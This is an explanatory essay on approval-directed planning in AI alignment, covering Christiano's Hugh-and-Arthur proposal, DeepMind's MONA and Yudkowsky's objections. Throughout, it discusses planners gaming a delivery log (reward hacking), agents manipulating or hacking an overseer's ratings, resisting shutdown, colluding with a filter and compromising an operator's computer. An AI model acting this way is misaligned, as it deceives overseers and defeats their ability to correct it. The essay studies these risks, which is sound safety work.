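# Planning for an Overseer's Approval Instead of for Predicted Outcomes

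## Scoring a plan by its predicted outcome and scoring it by an overseer's approval

An automated planner usually predicts the results of each course of action and picks the one with the best predicted results. In approval-directed planning, an idea from AI safety, the system instead picks the course of action that an overseer (a person or group) would rate highest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in 2014, and a team at Google DeepMind published experiments with a related training method in 2025.

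A system that pursues a particular outcome has a reason to gather resources, keep itself running and get around anyone who stands in its way, even if its designers described the outcome wrongly. Scoring plans by approval is appealing because a system that seeks only a good rating for its next plan may have no such reason. But overseers care about outcomes too, and a planner can raise its rating either by improving the plan or by influencing the overseer. Researchers disagree about how much of the original problem scoring by approval removes.

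### The two rules

A planner generates candidate plans or actions and selects among them by a score. It also needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict what would follow from each plan. In the classical version, described in teaching notes from the University of Rochester, the planner starts with descriptions of the initial state and the goal state, and a set of operators that each make some facts true and others false. It then searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to the goal. Its score has only two values, since a plan either reaches the goal or doesn't.

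The goal description is the weak point. People who write one can fail to foresee all the ways a plan might change its surroundings, so the planner can cause side effects that nobody thought to forbid. The position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* raises this worry about foresight. One response is to write better goals, and another is to score plans by something other than their predicted outcomes.

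| Outcome-scored search | Approval-scored search |
|---|---|
| Choose the plan p that maximizes E[U(final state) given p] | Choose the plan p that maximizes E[A(p)] |

E is the expected value, the average over every possibility the planner's model allows, weighted by probability. U is a utility function, which assigns a number to every state the world could be in after the plan has finished. A is the rating the overseer gives the plan itself, after thinking it over and before anyone carries it out. The planner has to predict this rating, so A also appears inside an expectation. Christiano compares the two designs in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* and writes the rating as V(a), the extent to which the human operator would consider action a to be good "upon reflection".

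Both rules pick the plan with the highest score, and both can use the same world model, but they need it to predict different things. For a haulage problem, the model must forecast roads, engines and customers under the outcome rule, but only the overseer's judgement under the approval rule. The roads then matter only as far as the overseer would take them into account.

### A delivery planner

Suppose a parcel company asks a planner to improve its on-time deliveries, and the planner proposes four plans. The company measures its on-time rate with a log its drivers fill in. In the table (all figures invented), the measured gain is the change in the logged rate, in percentage points. The true gain is the change customers would notice, and the overseer's rating runs from 0 to 10.

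| Plan | Measured gain | True gain | Overseer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute the trucks | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| An opaque but excellent schedule | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Change how drivers log deliveries | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A weak plan in persuasive prose | 1 | 1 | 9 |

A search that ranks plans by measured gain picks the logging change. Letting drivers log a parcel as delivered when they turn into the street raises the on-time rate by 15 points without making any parcel arrive sooner. It also leaves the company worse off, because its log no longer records late parcels.

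Search on approval rejects that plan without anyone having to repair the metric, because the overseer reads it, sees what it is and rates it 0. It selects the persuasive plan instead, which she rates 9 but which gains customers only one point. If the planner never generates the persuasive plan, approval selects the rerouting, rated 5, and customers gain six points. How well the approval rule works therefore depends heavily on which other plans are available. A more powerful generator can make the results worse under either rule, since it finds more ways to change the log and to sway the overseer.

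Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in Arbital's *User maximization* (2016) that if the quantity to maximize includes an interaction with the user, the designer has told the AI to optimize the user. Christiano concedes that this applies to systems that learn from human ratings. Their proposals may come to distort people's judgement as soon as they see them, and he reports that some safety researchers consider this fatal to the approach.

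Neither search picks the schedule, which is the best plan by a wide margin. The overseer's score of 2 is understandable, because she can't follow why the schedule would work or tell it apart from an opaque schedule that would strand half the fleet. The DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) discusses a real counterpart, Move 37 in the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. *MONA* suggests that a system that had to rely on human foresight would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to reach. Go is an easier case, though, because AlphaGo's designers could specify winning perfectly. Where the score might be wrong, a high-scoring plan that the overseer can't understand could be a discovery or could be exploiting the error, and she may have no way to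 tell which.

### Reward, value and horizon

The delivery planner picks once, from four finished plans. Many systems instead act step by step and learn from feedback, and for them designers usually express the score as a reward, a number that the system receives after each step. The value function gives the total future reward to expect from a state, or from an action taken in that state. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action a that maximizes

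r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

where r is the reward for taking that action in state s, and v(s′) is the value of the state that comes next. Designers commonly shrink each later reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the present score. With γ at 0 it adds nothing. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards influence the training or the choice of the present action.

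A long horizon makes instrumental subgoals worthwhile. These are things a system seeks because they help with many goals, such as resources or continued operation. If the delivery planner ran the depot from week to week, requesting twenty more vans would bring no benefit in the first week but a considerable one over the year. The same is largely true of getting a larger budget or staying switched on. Leading arguments that advanced AI will seek power generalize from cases like this. They rely on the claim that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, according to the philosopher David Thorstad, who sets out to challenge the inference in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

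Reward hacking means scoring highly through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. The logging change is a single-step hack. Other hacks take several steps, with an early action that earns little by itself but sets up a later payoff. DeepMind tries to prevent these multi-step hacks in its experiments.

### When a planner prefers some states of the world

A world-state preference is a disposition to steer towards some states of the world over others, by whatever actions lead there. Having a utility function is not enough to give a planner such a preference, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, built an argument on this observation, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* retells it using the example of a creature that only twitches.

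*Two Tales of AI Takeover* illustrates the clause about actions with a rat that still heads for the food when the experimenter changes its starting position. The equivalent test for the delivery planner is to close a bridge or remove a third of the vans. A planner with a preference about the log changes its plan and, if it can, still achieves the same 15 points.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from other preferences. Preferences over future states depend only on how the world is after a course of action ends, typically long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. In an example he adapts from Yudkowsky, a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap it back, and keeps repeating this. The customer is wasting his money if he cares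 which pizza he ends up eating. But if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, he is getting something for his money, and no ranking of final pizzas can describe that preference.

This matters for safety because some of what people want from a machine isn't about final states either. Byrnes's example is "the humans will remain in control". The nearest final-state version is that humans end up in control, and a planner could satisfy that by disempowering everyone now and handing power back much later. He sketches a planner that scores each plan twice, once for how many paperclips there will be in the end and once for whether humans stay in control throughout, and picks a plan that does well on both. One commenter told him to write the control score in mathematics, for a toy environment, before expecting anyone to believe in it, which seems fair. The sketch does show that a score can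 combine the two kinds of preference, so a planner can give more or less weight to outcomes.

None of this requires a body or any power to act. The delivery planner only prints text, but it still chooses that text by predicting the state of the log that would follow. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by the blogger Raemon, makes the same point with a larger task, in a partly fictionalized dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The dialogue considers asking an oracle (a system that answers questions and does nothing else) for a plan to cure cancer, and ranking every possible plan by how likely it is to work. Wentworth's character argues that most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to human values, because specifying those values takes far more information than specifying how to pursue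 a goal effectively. The problem comes from searching for a plan that is likely to work, so it arises no matter who carries out the plan.

Richard Ngo, whose debate with Yudkowsky had prompted the dialogue, objected that the argument has the same form for winning a game of chess, where it plainly fails, as for taking over the galaxy, where he would accept it. Whether it holds must therefore depend on the task, and the dialogue doesn't establish whether it holds for curing cancer. He thought early systems could have a strong advantage in science and a strong disadvantage at seizing power. The engineer K. Eric Drexler takes a similar view of design work. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a system that repeatedly formulates, simulates and scores candidate designs, for ends with limits in space, time and value, and argues that none of its components has the task of optimizing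 a utility function over states of the world. Ngo and Drexler are probably right that a search over delivery routes won't lead to a takeover. But their replies concern how far a planner's preferences extend, and taking away its power to act doesn't change what it selects for.

### Where concern for outcomes can sit

Replacing U with A removes the predicted outcome from the planner's score. The overseer may still approve plans because of their expected outcomes, or the planner may still pursue outcomes through its internal search and learned motives.

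The overseer gave the rerouting a 5 because she expected parcels to arrive sooner. If she always rates plans this way, then A(p) is itself an expected utility, E[U(final state) given p], but it uses her forecast instead of the planner's and her own idea of a good result instead of the log. These differences are why the schedule scores 2 and the logging change scores 0. Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to be the one concerned with outcomes. They define approval as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, and they rule out approval that depends on observing what the action led to.

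A planner may also pursue outcomes in its internal decisions. It has to run calculations to predict a rating, and it may choose each calculation for the result it will produce. In his Arbital essay, Christiano considers two ways to organize these decisions. Each could aim to raise the approval of the final action, or each could have its own approval score. He prefers separate scores where they are feasible, but doubts that the first arrangement does much harm, because a bad internal choice can hurt people only through an action, and the overseer would give that action a low rating.

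That reply covers searches that can affect the world only through the action under review. It helps less with motives that a system picks up in training, because different motives can produce the same well-rated behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit of their own method. The method removes an incentive that training would otherwise supply, but if developers instil a "character" in a model, that character may pursue reward hacks that the training does not directly encourage.

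### Approval as a target and approval as a gate

A designer can use the overseer's approval as a target or as a gate. If it is the target, the planner searches for the plan the overseer rates highest. If it is a gate, the planner first searches for a plan by predicted outcome, and the overseer then accepts or rejects what the search finds.

The same plans and ratings give a different result if the overseer accepts any plan she rates at 4 or more and the search offers her plans in order of measured gain. She refuses the logging change and then the schedule, and accepts the rerouting. The search never offers her the persuasive plan, because its measured gain of 1 ranks it last.

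This result is better than the one from using approval as a target, but every plan that reaches the gate still comes from a search for measured gain. Suppose we add a fifth plan, a subtler change to the log with a measured gain of 14, a true gain of 0 and a rating of 6, because the overseer misses the trick. It is second in the queue, and she lets it through. Using approval as a target would still select the persuasive plan, and would select the subtle one if the persuasive plan were absent. Raemon's dialogue describes two problems with inspecting plans after the search: the inspector may be unable to tell which plans are unfriendly, and may have to read many before finding a good one. Training the planner to output only reasonable-seeming plans is not an obvious fix, since that turns the gate into a target and the planner might learn to produce deceptive plans.

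A further choice is whether the planner tries to get its plan through the gate. Drexler distinguishes advice that a system optimizes for results from advice that it optimizes for results on condition that the client accepts it. Suppose the chance of acceptance is a tenth of the overseer's rating. A planner that optimizes for results multiplies each plan's measured gain by that chance, so the rerouting scores 3, the schedule 2, the persuasive plan 0.9 and the logging change 0. If the planner can
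 describe any plan in the prose that earned the weak one its 9, the schedule rises to 9 and the logging change to 13.5, so wording alone more than quadruples the best available score. Under the conditional rule, the planner ignores the chance of acceptance and gains nothing from the wording. The logging change again scores highest, at 15, and the overseer refuses it after reading a plain description.

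The conditional rule therefore addresses manipulation but does not fix the faulty metric. Drexler acknowledges that excluding options that satisfy an objective perversely depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. He would have the system present several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, so that no one has to settle on a single utility function in advance. He also expects competition to work against this, because developers who depend on demand for their systems' advice have a reason to make it appealing, whether or not it helps the client.

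## 2014–2016: Christiano's proposal for agents that do what an overseer would rate highest

Drexler's system searches for plans based on their results, and the client judges them afterwards. Christiano had dropped the search by results about four years earlier, in *Approval directed agents* (December 2014). He thought it an open question whether advanced machines needed goals of the kind that most people working on AI safety then assumed they would pursue. Those people were asking how to make such goals agreeable.

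### Hugh and Arthur

The essay describes a human overseer called Hugh and an approval-directed agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Someone still has to define "the rating Hugh would give" for the machine. Christiano assumes a black box that handles the hard engineering and asks what a programmer would write around it. If the box can assign a probability to any English sentence, the programmer has little to write. He describes a Hugh who understands the situation and has a few hours to rate action a from 0 to 1, asks the box what Hugh would answer, and repeats the question for every action. Replacing Hugh with a wiser overseer only takes a change of wording. If the box accepts only exact mathematical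 statements, the programmer needs an algorithm that represents Hugh's considered judgement. Christiano had written some candidate definitions but wasn't confident in them. He least liked the case where the box learns only from examples, because the ratings Hugh has actually entered are then the only definition it gets. This case is also the closest to how developers train neural networks, and he later added a note saying he thought the idea could work there.

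The method's obvious drawback is that Arthur's decisions can be no better than the less capable of Arthur and Hugh could make, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. In chess, Arthur makes moves that Hugh would consider good after long thought, even if other moves are better. If Hugh is a club player, Arthur plays like a club player with plenty of time on the clock. The same limit rules out the delivery company's opaque schedule, which would have gained ten points but got a rating of 2.

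### Raising the limit

One of Christiano's arguments for building such an agent applies even if the limit remains. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs at once while he spends the day on the beach. That may be all people want from automating routine work.

His other suggestions make the hypothetical Hugh more capable than the real one. This Hugh can think about a single decision for longer than would be practical, and he can have powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Arthur then has the difficult task of predicting the verdict of a process that nobody may ever run.

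Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of the final move. A club player can sensibly say that a line which exposes the king deserves a deeper look. If Arthur makes billions of such choices, each of which Hugh would endorse after careful thought, the resulting move can be far better than any Hugh would find himself. Christiano grants that the whole system may then make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he counts this as a feature. This helps the strength of the chess, but Hugh can no longer reject the final move on its merits, so the system's safety depends on many well-judged steps adding up to a good action. Discussing the essay with a critic, Christiano called this his largest concern. He thought low-level approval might produce high-level approval less reliably than small goals produce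 large ones.

Finally, the two parties can improve together. Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him while he rates, or oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano relates this to "indirect normativity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. Evaluating the whole future of the universe would take an extraordinarily wise judge, but Christiano would start with a simple agent and a simple overseer. He expects the process to eventually produce the wise judge as long as the simple overseers approve of scaling up and can recognise an appropriate improvement. The second condition is hard to meet, because an overseer could mistake a persuasive proposal for an improvement, and the next round would then build on that mistake.

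### The advantages Christiano claims

A machine with the wrong goal has a reason to keep it, because under a new goal it would do less for the old one. Christiano calls this lock-in and thinks it affects subtler design choices too. Designers might give a machine a bad decision theory (the rule that turns its beliefs and preferences into choices), a bad prior (the probabilities it starts from before it has any evidence) or a bad way of handling infinite quantities. An approval-directed agent like Arthur is committed to very little of this. If his decision theory begins to recommend something repugnant, Hugh would rate that action badly, so Arthur won't take it. Arthur will also find and repair the flaw if Hugh would want him to, and can even change his overseer if Hugh would approve. This makes Arthur only as stable as Hugh, since a manipulator would only have to persuade Hugh once to hand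 over the job of overseer.

Deference works in a similar way. In his later Arbital essay, Christiano considers an agent whose user has firmly told it to switch off, but which believes it could serve her better by continuing to run. An agent that maximizes its own conception of her welfare has a reason to stay on. If an approval-directed agent predicts that she would rate shutting down higher, it shuts down. She might make an exception for an emergency about which the agent has good information, but the decision would be hers. Christiano applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's case of an agent that considers disassembling the user's brain to learn everything it contains about her preferences. The agent needs very little insight to predict that she would object. Christiano admits that this approach does not explain how a machine should come to doubt its own reasoning, since it leaves that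 problem to the overseer.

Christiano's claim about mistakes is more contentious. He argues that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". He imagines a Hugh so apathetic that he evaluates every action superficially. Christiano says these ratings would just produce a lackadaisical agent, and people would soon notice. A slightly wrong goal, by contrast, can set a capable machine against its users and give it a reason to hide the error. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of that ability is wasted, which trial and error can fix.

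This is convincing if Arthur chooses among a few ordinary actions. It is much less convincing if he searches widely, because a superficial rater is easily impressed. The delivery company's weak but persuasively written plan got a 9, and a wider search would find more plans like it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejected the whole idea of planning for an overseer's approval in 2022 on related grounds.

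Christiano discusses one way the failure could be malicious. If Hugh accidentally specifies a different overseer, that overseer will want to keep its influence, so it will approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, who would otherwise notice the error and correct it. The agent would then have a motive to deceive Hugh. Christiano doubts that a botched attempt to specify Hugh would happen to specify another mind as intelligent as Hugh's, and expects it to fail innocuously.

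### Rating a risky bridge

Christiano's basic rule is that Hugh should give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences. If Arthur knew exactly how Hugh would rate each action, Hugh could give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, and Arthur would in effect follow his instructions. Usually Arthur is uncertain, so the sizes of the ratings matter.

Suppose Arthur is about to drive across a bridge and believes there is a 1% chance that it will collapse. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. The alternative is a detour. Hugh gives a 1 to whichever action is really the best and a 0 to the other, so crossing gets the 1 if the bridge is sound and the detour gets it if the bridge is about to fall. The expected ratings are

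crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

and Arthur drives onto the bridge. It has picked the action most likely to be the best one, and nothing in the ratings reflects how bad it would be to be wrong.

Christiano offers two repairs. Hugh can rate actions by what was best given Arthur's information, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. Or he can let the ratings reflect the stakes. To put figures on this (they are not Christiano's), let a safe crossing get 1, a collapse −1000 and the detour 0.9. Now

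crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −9.01

detour: 0.9

and Arthur takes the detour. It would cross only if the chance of collapse were below about 1 in 10,000.

On Christiano's own scale, which runs from 0 to 1, someone with the same preferences would rate a collapse 0, the detour 0.9999 and a safe crossing 1. Most people couldn't give ratings that fine, so there is a practical case for his advice to use both repairs. He adds that both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

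Rating by stakes also makes the score depend on outcomes again. With these numbers, Arthur's expected approval is an expected utility calculated from Arthur's probabilities and Hugh's values, so for this one decision Arthur chooses exactly as an outcome-scored planner with Hugh's utility function would. The two designs still differ over longer periods, because Arthur maximizes the rating of its present action and doesn't accept a lower rating now to get higher ones later.

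### Two boxes and a diamond

Hugh's ratings already depend on consequences, but Christiano argues in the Arbital essay that a utility function would be harder for him to provide, because judging a whole future requires far more reflection than judging an action. A future may last for billions of years and contain worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To evaluate it properly, people might have to learn things humanity doesn't yet know and decide what kind of society they want. They only need to know what a machine knows to evaluate its actions well enough to guide it.

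In his example, a machine must choose between box A and box B, one of which contains a diamond. Enough reflection would reveal which one. But to make an approval-directed agent choose well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, using the agent's evidence and at least as much time to think as the agent has.

Suppose the agent's evidence gives box A a 70% probability of holding the diamond. The overseer will examine all of that evidence, and perhaps more, then rate each box by the probability she assigns it. She may finish at 95% or at 20%, but the agent's best forecast of her final probability is 70%. If it expected her to finish higher, it would already have raised its own estimate. Predicting her judgement therefore ranks the boxes the same way as predicting where the diamond is.

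The argument fails if the overseer misses something. Suppose the agent notices a scratch that points to box A, while the overseer sees only a label that points to box B. An agent that accurately predicts her ratings will open box B, even though it has good reason to expect nothing inside. The opaque schedule presents the same problem.

When the condition does hold, the overseer's hypothetical reflection can be short, which Christiano thinks has two benefits. First, what a person would say after a few hours at his desk is fairly close to ordinary life, whereas someone who thought for a very long time might stop caring about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. Second, real people can carry out short reflection with help from AI systems, and their verdicts can serve as training data. Christiano says developers could build the resulting system right away. The drawback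 is that the reflection has to fit into something like a week of real work, and he leaves open whether that is enough time to inform people about everything their systems have taken into account.

### Learning approval from examples

What Hugh types at his keyboard didn't matter while he was hypothetical, but it does once Arthur is trained on real ratings. In the version that *Approval directed agents* describes, Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of what its sensors will observe at each time step and what approval each possible action at each step will receive. At step T, it takes the action with the highest expected approval for that step. Time then advances one step, and Arthur records the next observation. Hugh can enter a rating at any time for any action at any past step, including actions Arthur didn't take.

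A clever enough Arthur will realize that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh eventually types. The standard cautionary comparison is with AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and acts to maximize its total future reward. AIXI would seize control of its reward signal if it could. Christiano says that Arthur, by contrast, "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

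A critic soon pointed out that Arthur looks like AIXI with an optimization horizon of one step. Such an agent would not carry out a long plan to seize control of the ratings, but it would still seize control if a single action were enough. Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating in two ways. It determines which action gets rated, and it may change how Hugh rates things. One-step AIXI considers both effects, while Arthur considers only the first.

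He illustrated this with an action X that makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and an action Y that Hugh always rates 0.1 above X. With a starting rating of 0.5 for X, the possible ratings are these:

| | Hugh's rating of X | Hugh's rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| If Arthur does X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| If Arthur does Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

One-step AIXI compares the rating X would get if it did X, 0.7, with the rating Y would get if it did Y, 0.6. It does X because doing X inflates the ratings. Arthur instead forms a belief about which row it will be in and compares the two ratings in that row. Y has the higher rating in both rows, so Arthur does Y. Hugh has to rate some actions that Arthur didn't take, because otherwise Arthur couldn't learn the other entries in a row.

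This removes one motive for manipulation, but an action may also reverse Hugh's preferences. For example, Hugh might rate doing nothing at 0.8 and hacking his mind at 0, while a hacked Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0 and hacking at 1. One-step AIXI compares 0.8 with 1 and hacks. Arthur must first estimate the probability p that it will hack. Its expected rating is then 0.8 × (1 − p) for doing nothing and p for hacking. If p is 0.1, these are 0.72 and 0.1, so Arthur does nothing. If p is 0.5, they are 0.4 and 0.5, so it hacks. Arthur's expectation about whether it will hack is therefore self-fulfilling.

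Christiano accepted that the belief could become self-fulfilling and that something at a lower level of the agent would have to decide which such belief came true. He wanted most of the protection to come from keeping actions too small to contain a whole attack and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action never happened, rather than the distinction from AIXI. Work in 2019 and 2020 addressed separately what the overseer should be allowed to observe.

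Other people could exploit the same dependence on future ratings. Anyone who later gains access to the terminal can enter their own approvals, and Arthur may respond as soon as it expects those approvals, before they are entered. In the worst case, Arthur's response gives the intruder access. Christiano thought the scheme was a considerable improvement on AIXI, but he wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

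### Whether predicting approval needs goals inside

Arthur may look approval-directed from outside but still be goal-directed internally, if it runs each calculation because the answer will help it predict Hugh. Christiano thought this was probably the most important question to follow up, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

In the notation of Christiano's Arbital essay, the system can make every internal decision to increase V(a), the overseer's approval of its final action. Alternatively, each internal decision i can have its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the available options aᵢ by how good a step the overseer would consider each to be.

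The delivery planner shows how much these can differ. Suppose that halfway through its work it can take either of two steps. Simulating tomorrow's traffic will lead it to the rerouting, which the overseer would rate 5. Searching her past ratings for phrases she has never questioned will lead it to the persuasive plan, which she would rate 9. A planner that works to raise V(a) searches the ratings. If each step has its own score, the planner must predict how the overseer would rate the search itself. She would rate it 0 whatever it led to, so the planner simulates the traffic.

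This is why Christiano thinks an internally approval-directed agent wouldn't exploit Hugh's errors. An agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might find an action he rates highly only because he doesn't understand it. The agent with approved steps has no step meant to find such actions. *Approval directed agents* says that actions that win reported approval without real approval don't "lead to approval for approved reasons". In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano applies the argument to software. An overseer with insight into the agent's thinking would disapprove of a search for unknown security holes that could be used to obtain maximal approval. If her approval governs the process, that search shouldn't happen.

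The argument works only if Hugh, the overseer, is coherent enough that the steps he likes add up to behaviour he likes, and if he can recognise a bad step when he sees one. A later reader objected that applying approval to the agent's internal steps only moves Hugh's errors down a level. The objection has some merit. Even an honest planner would study Hugh's past ratings to learn what he cares about, so a single calculation that learns his values may look the same as one that learns his weaknesses.

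An agent also cannot choose every internal step by working out whether Hugh would approve of it, because working that out would itself involve steps such as copying data between registers. A program carries out such steps because they are the next instructions. Christiano replies that goal-directed systems have the same limit. A chess program does not check whether each instruction will help it win. Programmers, or a training process, choose its low-level routines because they tend to serve the program's overall goal, and routines can be chosen to support approved behaviour in the same way.

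That resolves the regress, but it leaves the practical problem of how the system acquires the routines. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the final output and adjusts every internal weight to reduce it. Christiano says one can think of backpropagation as a crude rule for estimating each Vᵢ from V. If the rule is too crude, the system in effect falls back on choosing its internal steps to raise V(a). He expects little harm from this. The exception he considers is extortion, in which an outsider threatens one component, such as the one that manages memory, to make it forget a critical fact, but he doesn't take that risk very seriously.

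IssaRice's wiki page *Possibility of act-based agents* collects sceptics' arguments that such agents may still have hidden goals, along with Christiano's answers. One group of sceptics doubts that act-based agents differ from goal-directed ones, because an agent that picks the action with the highest approval is still maximizing a score and has the usual reasons to trick whoever supplies it. Christiano answers with internal approval. He also argues that Hugh, the overseer, rates individual actions, so a long scheme to deceive him can go ahead only if each step wins high approval separately.

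The other group worries about the predictor. Hugh pursues goals, so a program that predicts him well may contain machinery for pursuing goals, for instance by treating him as a roughly rational agent and working out what such an agent would choose. A perfect predictor of this kind would be safe, but one that is good at planning and mediocre at working out what Hugh wants would be dangerous. It could match his judgements throughout training and then, in an unfamiliar case, give the highest rating to an excellent plan for the wrong objective. One commenter replied that ordinary learning methods could model human decisions much as they model the weather, with no planning faculty built in. This answers the claim that designers must understand planning before they can build the predictor, but training could still produce a planner that nobody designed. The commenter agreed that keeping such predictions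 accurate was an interesting problem.

In the 2014 essay, Christiano doubted that anyone could obtain an approval-directed agent by searching blindly through possible agents and keeping those that behaved well in tests. Data on approval would be scarce, the designers would have no control over the selected agent's internal workings, and good behaviour in the tests might not carry over to other situations. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, but humans do not reliably maximize it. He later changed his mind and said that approval-directed agents could probably be built through powerful blind search, or by gradually adjusting a neural network's weights. His priority became either to handle that setting or to find out exactly what prevented it.

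### A version that could be programmed

*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a design for that setting with two learning algorithms, A and B. A proposes an action. In 99 cases out of 100, the system carries it out. In the remaining case, B sees the proposal first and may challenge it. If B lets it pass, the system carries it out and B gets a payoff of 0. If B challenges it, the system notifies a human operator and takes no action yet. She gives each algorithm a payoff of +1 or −1, A's for the quality of the proposal and B's for whether the challenge was appropriate. Then A proposes a new action.

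B gains on average from a challenge only if the challenge is more likely than not to be appropriate, so an operator with well-trained algorithms shouldn't have to read many proposals. A can't predict which proposals she will read, and training teaches it to choose every action as though it will be scored. When she reads a proposal, she can use more copies of the system to find its faults and weigh them. These copies are more cautious than the original, and B may challenge everything they propose.

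The design depends on several demanding assumptions. The system must be nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them, and its explanations must be rigorous enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones. Christiano notes that training a drone to fly well is much easier than training it to explain why a particular motor command suits a particular situation. With her assistants' help, the operator must be able to judge an explanation as well as if she were as clever as they are. The system must also not learn to produce proposals that are useless but immune to criticism.

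Christiano concedes in his Arbital essay that proposals may come to distort the judgement of people who see them. He notes that the incentive to manipulate operates only when a human sees the action, not when the system carries it out. In the two-algorithm design, humans see only a small fraction of actions. But algorithm A learns only from those cases, so training favours manipulation wherever it earns a higher score than an honest proposal.

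Christiano's main defence is that the operator doesn't face a new system alone. By the time she meets it, she and other users will have dealt with many slightly less capable systems, and she can consult others of equal power while she decides. This may work against a deceptive argument, because B or another assistant can rebut it. It doesn't help against a threat, or against a proposal that compromises her computer and registers her approval before she has asked anyone. Christiano calls such attacks unrecoverable, and says it is unclear how well the design would withstand them once the systems were significantly more intelligent than their users. An earlier draft also included a slightly less intelligent filter that inspected each output before the operator did. He removed it when he realised that A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter, so that its limitations no longer guaranteed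 anything. He called the episode a possible "bad omen". For a more lasting solution, he looked again to the system's internals, and to training its processes of thought as well as its proposals. He could not yet say how the properties of a system built from approved parts would follow from the properties of those parts.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate their users and systems that learn their users' short-term preferences, and called them all act-based agents. He claimed that they tolerate errors well. A system needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Even a system with a rather inaccurate model of its user will conclude that it should ask her what to do and not manipulate her, and her answers will correct the model.

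Yudkowsky objected to this optimism. In Christiano's summary, a predictor might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but get their utility function, decision theory or starting probabilities slightly wrong. It might then predict that people would approve of an action that killed them, because that action came out best under its theory. Christiano was unconvinced. He thought any human would see this prediction as comically bad, and a capable machine should at least treat it as uncertain.

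Christiano argued the point further with a thought experiment. He supposed that someone had built a safe "genie", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that carries out short-term orders from people who check its plans and watch the results. He then imagined a new system that predicted what the humans would have said in nearly every case where the genie would have consulted them. He claimed that if the humans behaved sensibly, the new system would cause a catastrophe only if the original genie would have, or if it made a prediction that seemed obviously and badly wrong.

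Yudkowsky (2015) replied that "obviously wrong" would have to mean obvious to a human. He imagined ten barrels that the human can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The human finds the error absurd, but anyone with only the nine earlier answers would have made the same prediction. The barrels stand for parts of human judgement that don't follow from the others, such as basic values or a reluctance to give in to blackmail. An AI could learn nine of these perfectly and have no evidence about the tenth. Yudkowsky saw the possibility of such a gap as the reason to keep humans involved.

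Yudkowsky was more worried about small errors that accumulate. Suppose a person would raise an important objection in one round of instructions out of a hundred. The most likely reply in any single round doesn't include the objection, so a predictor that always gives the most likely reply will leave it out of all hundred rounds, which could be catastrophic. If the rounds were independent, a real person would have raised the objection at least once in about 63% of such runs. Drawing each reply at random from the predicted distribution would bring the objection back, but only if the predictor had estimated the 1% probability correctly. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to say that a good predictor would predict the objection becoming more likely as the rounds went by. He thought a system with partial knowledge of people could still miss it, particularly in a slow decline over a million rounds.

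Yudkowsky accepted most of Christiano's weaker claim, that replacing a safe genie's human with predictions of that human is safe if the predictions are really accurate. The two disagreed about how accurate the predictions would be and what would happen when the predictions were wrong. Christiano held that most mistakes about people would be ordinary errors, like mistakes about any other task, and would not turn the system towards alien aims. Yudkowsky compared the work to building a space shuttle, where one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy the vehicle, and suspected that Christiano saw less danger in small structural faults than he did.

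Christiano's reply is strongest for the examples he chose, because people's objection to being killed is evident in almost everything they say and do. It is weaker for the tenth barrel, an example set up so that the answer can't be inferred from earlier judgements, and where the system may not detect that it should ask. Christiano regarded it as an empirical question which parts of human judgement would be hard to learn. Yudkowsky was willing to have both approaches tried in parallel, but he feared that experiments on simple systems would mislead in either direction and that the decisive test would come only once a mistake could no longer be reversed.

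## 2019–2020: Judging the plan alone or judging what follows from it

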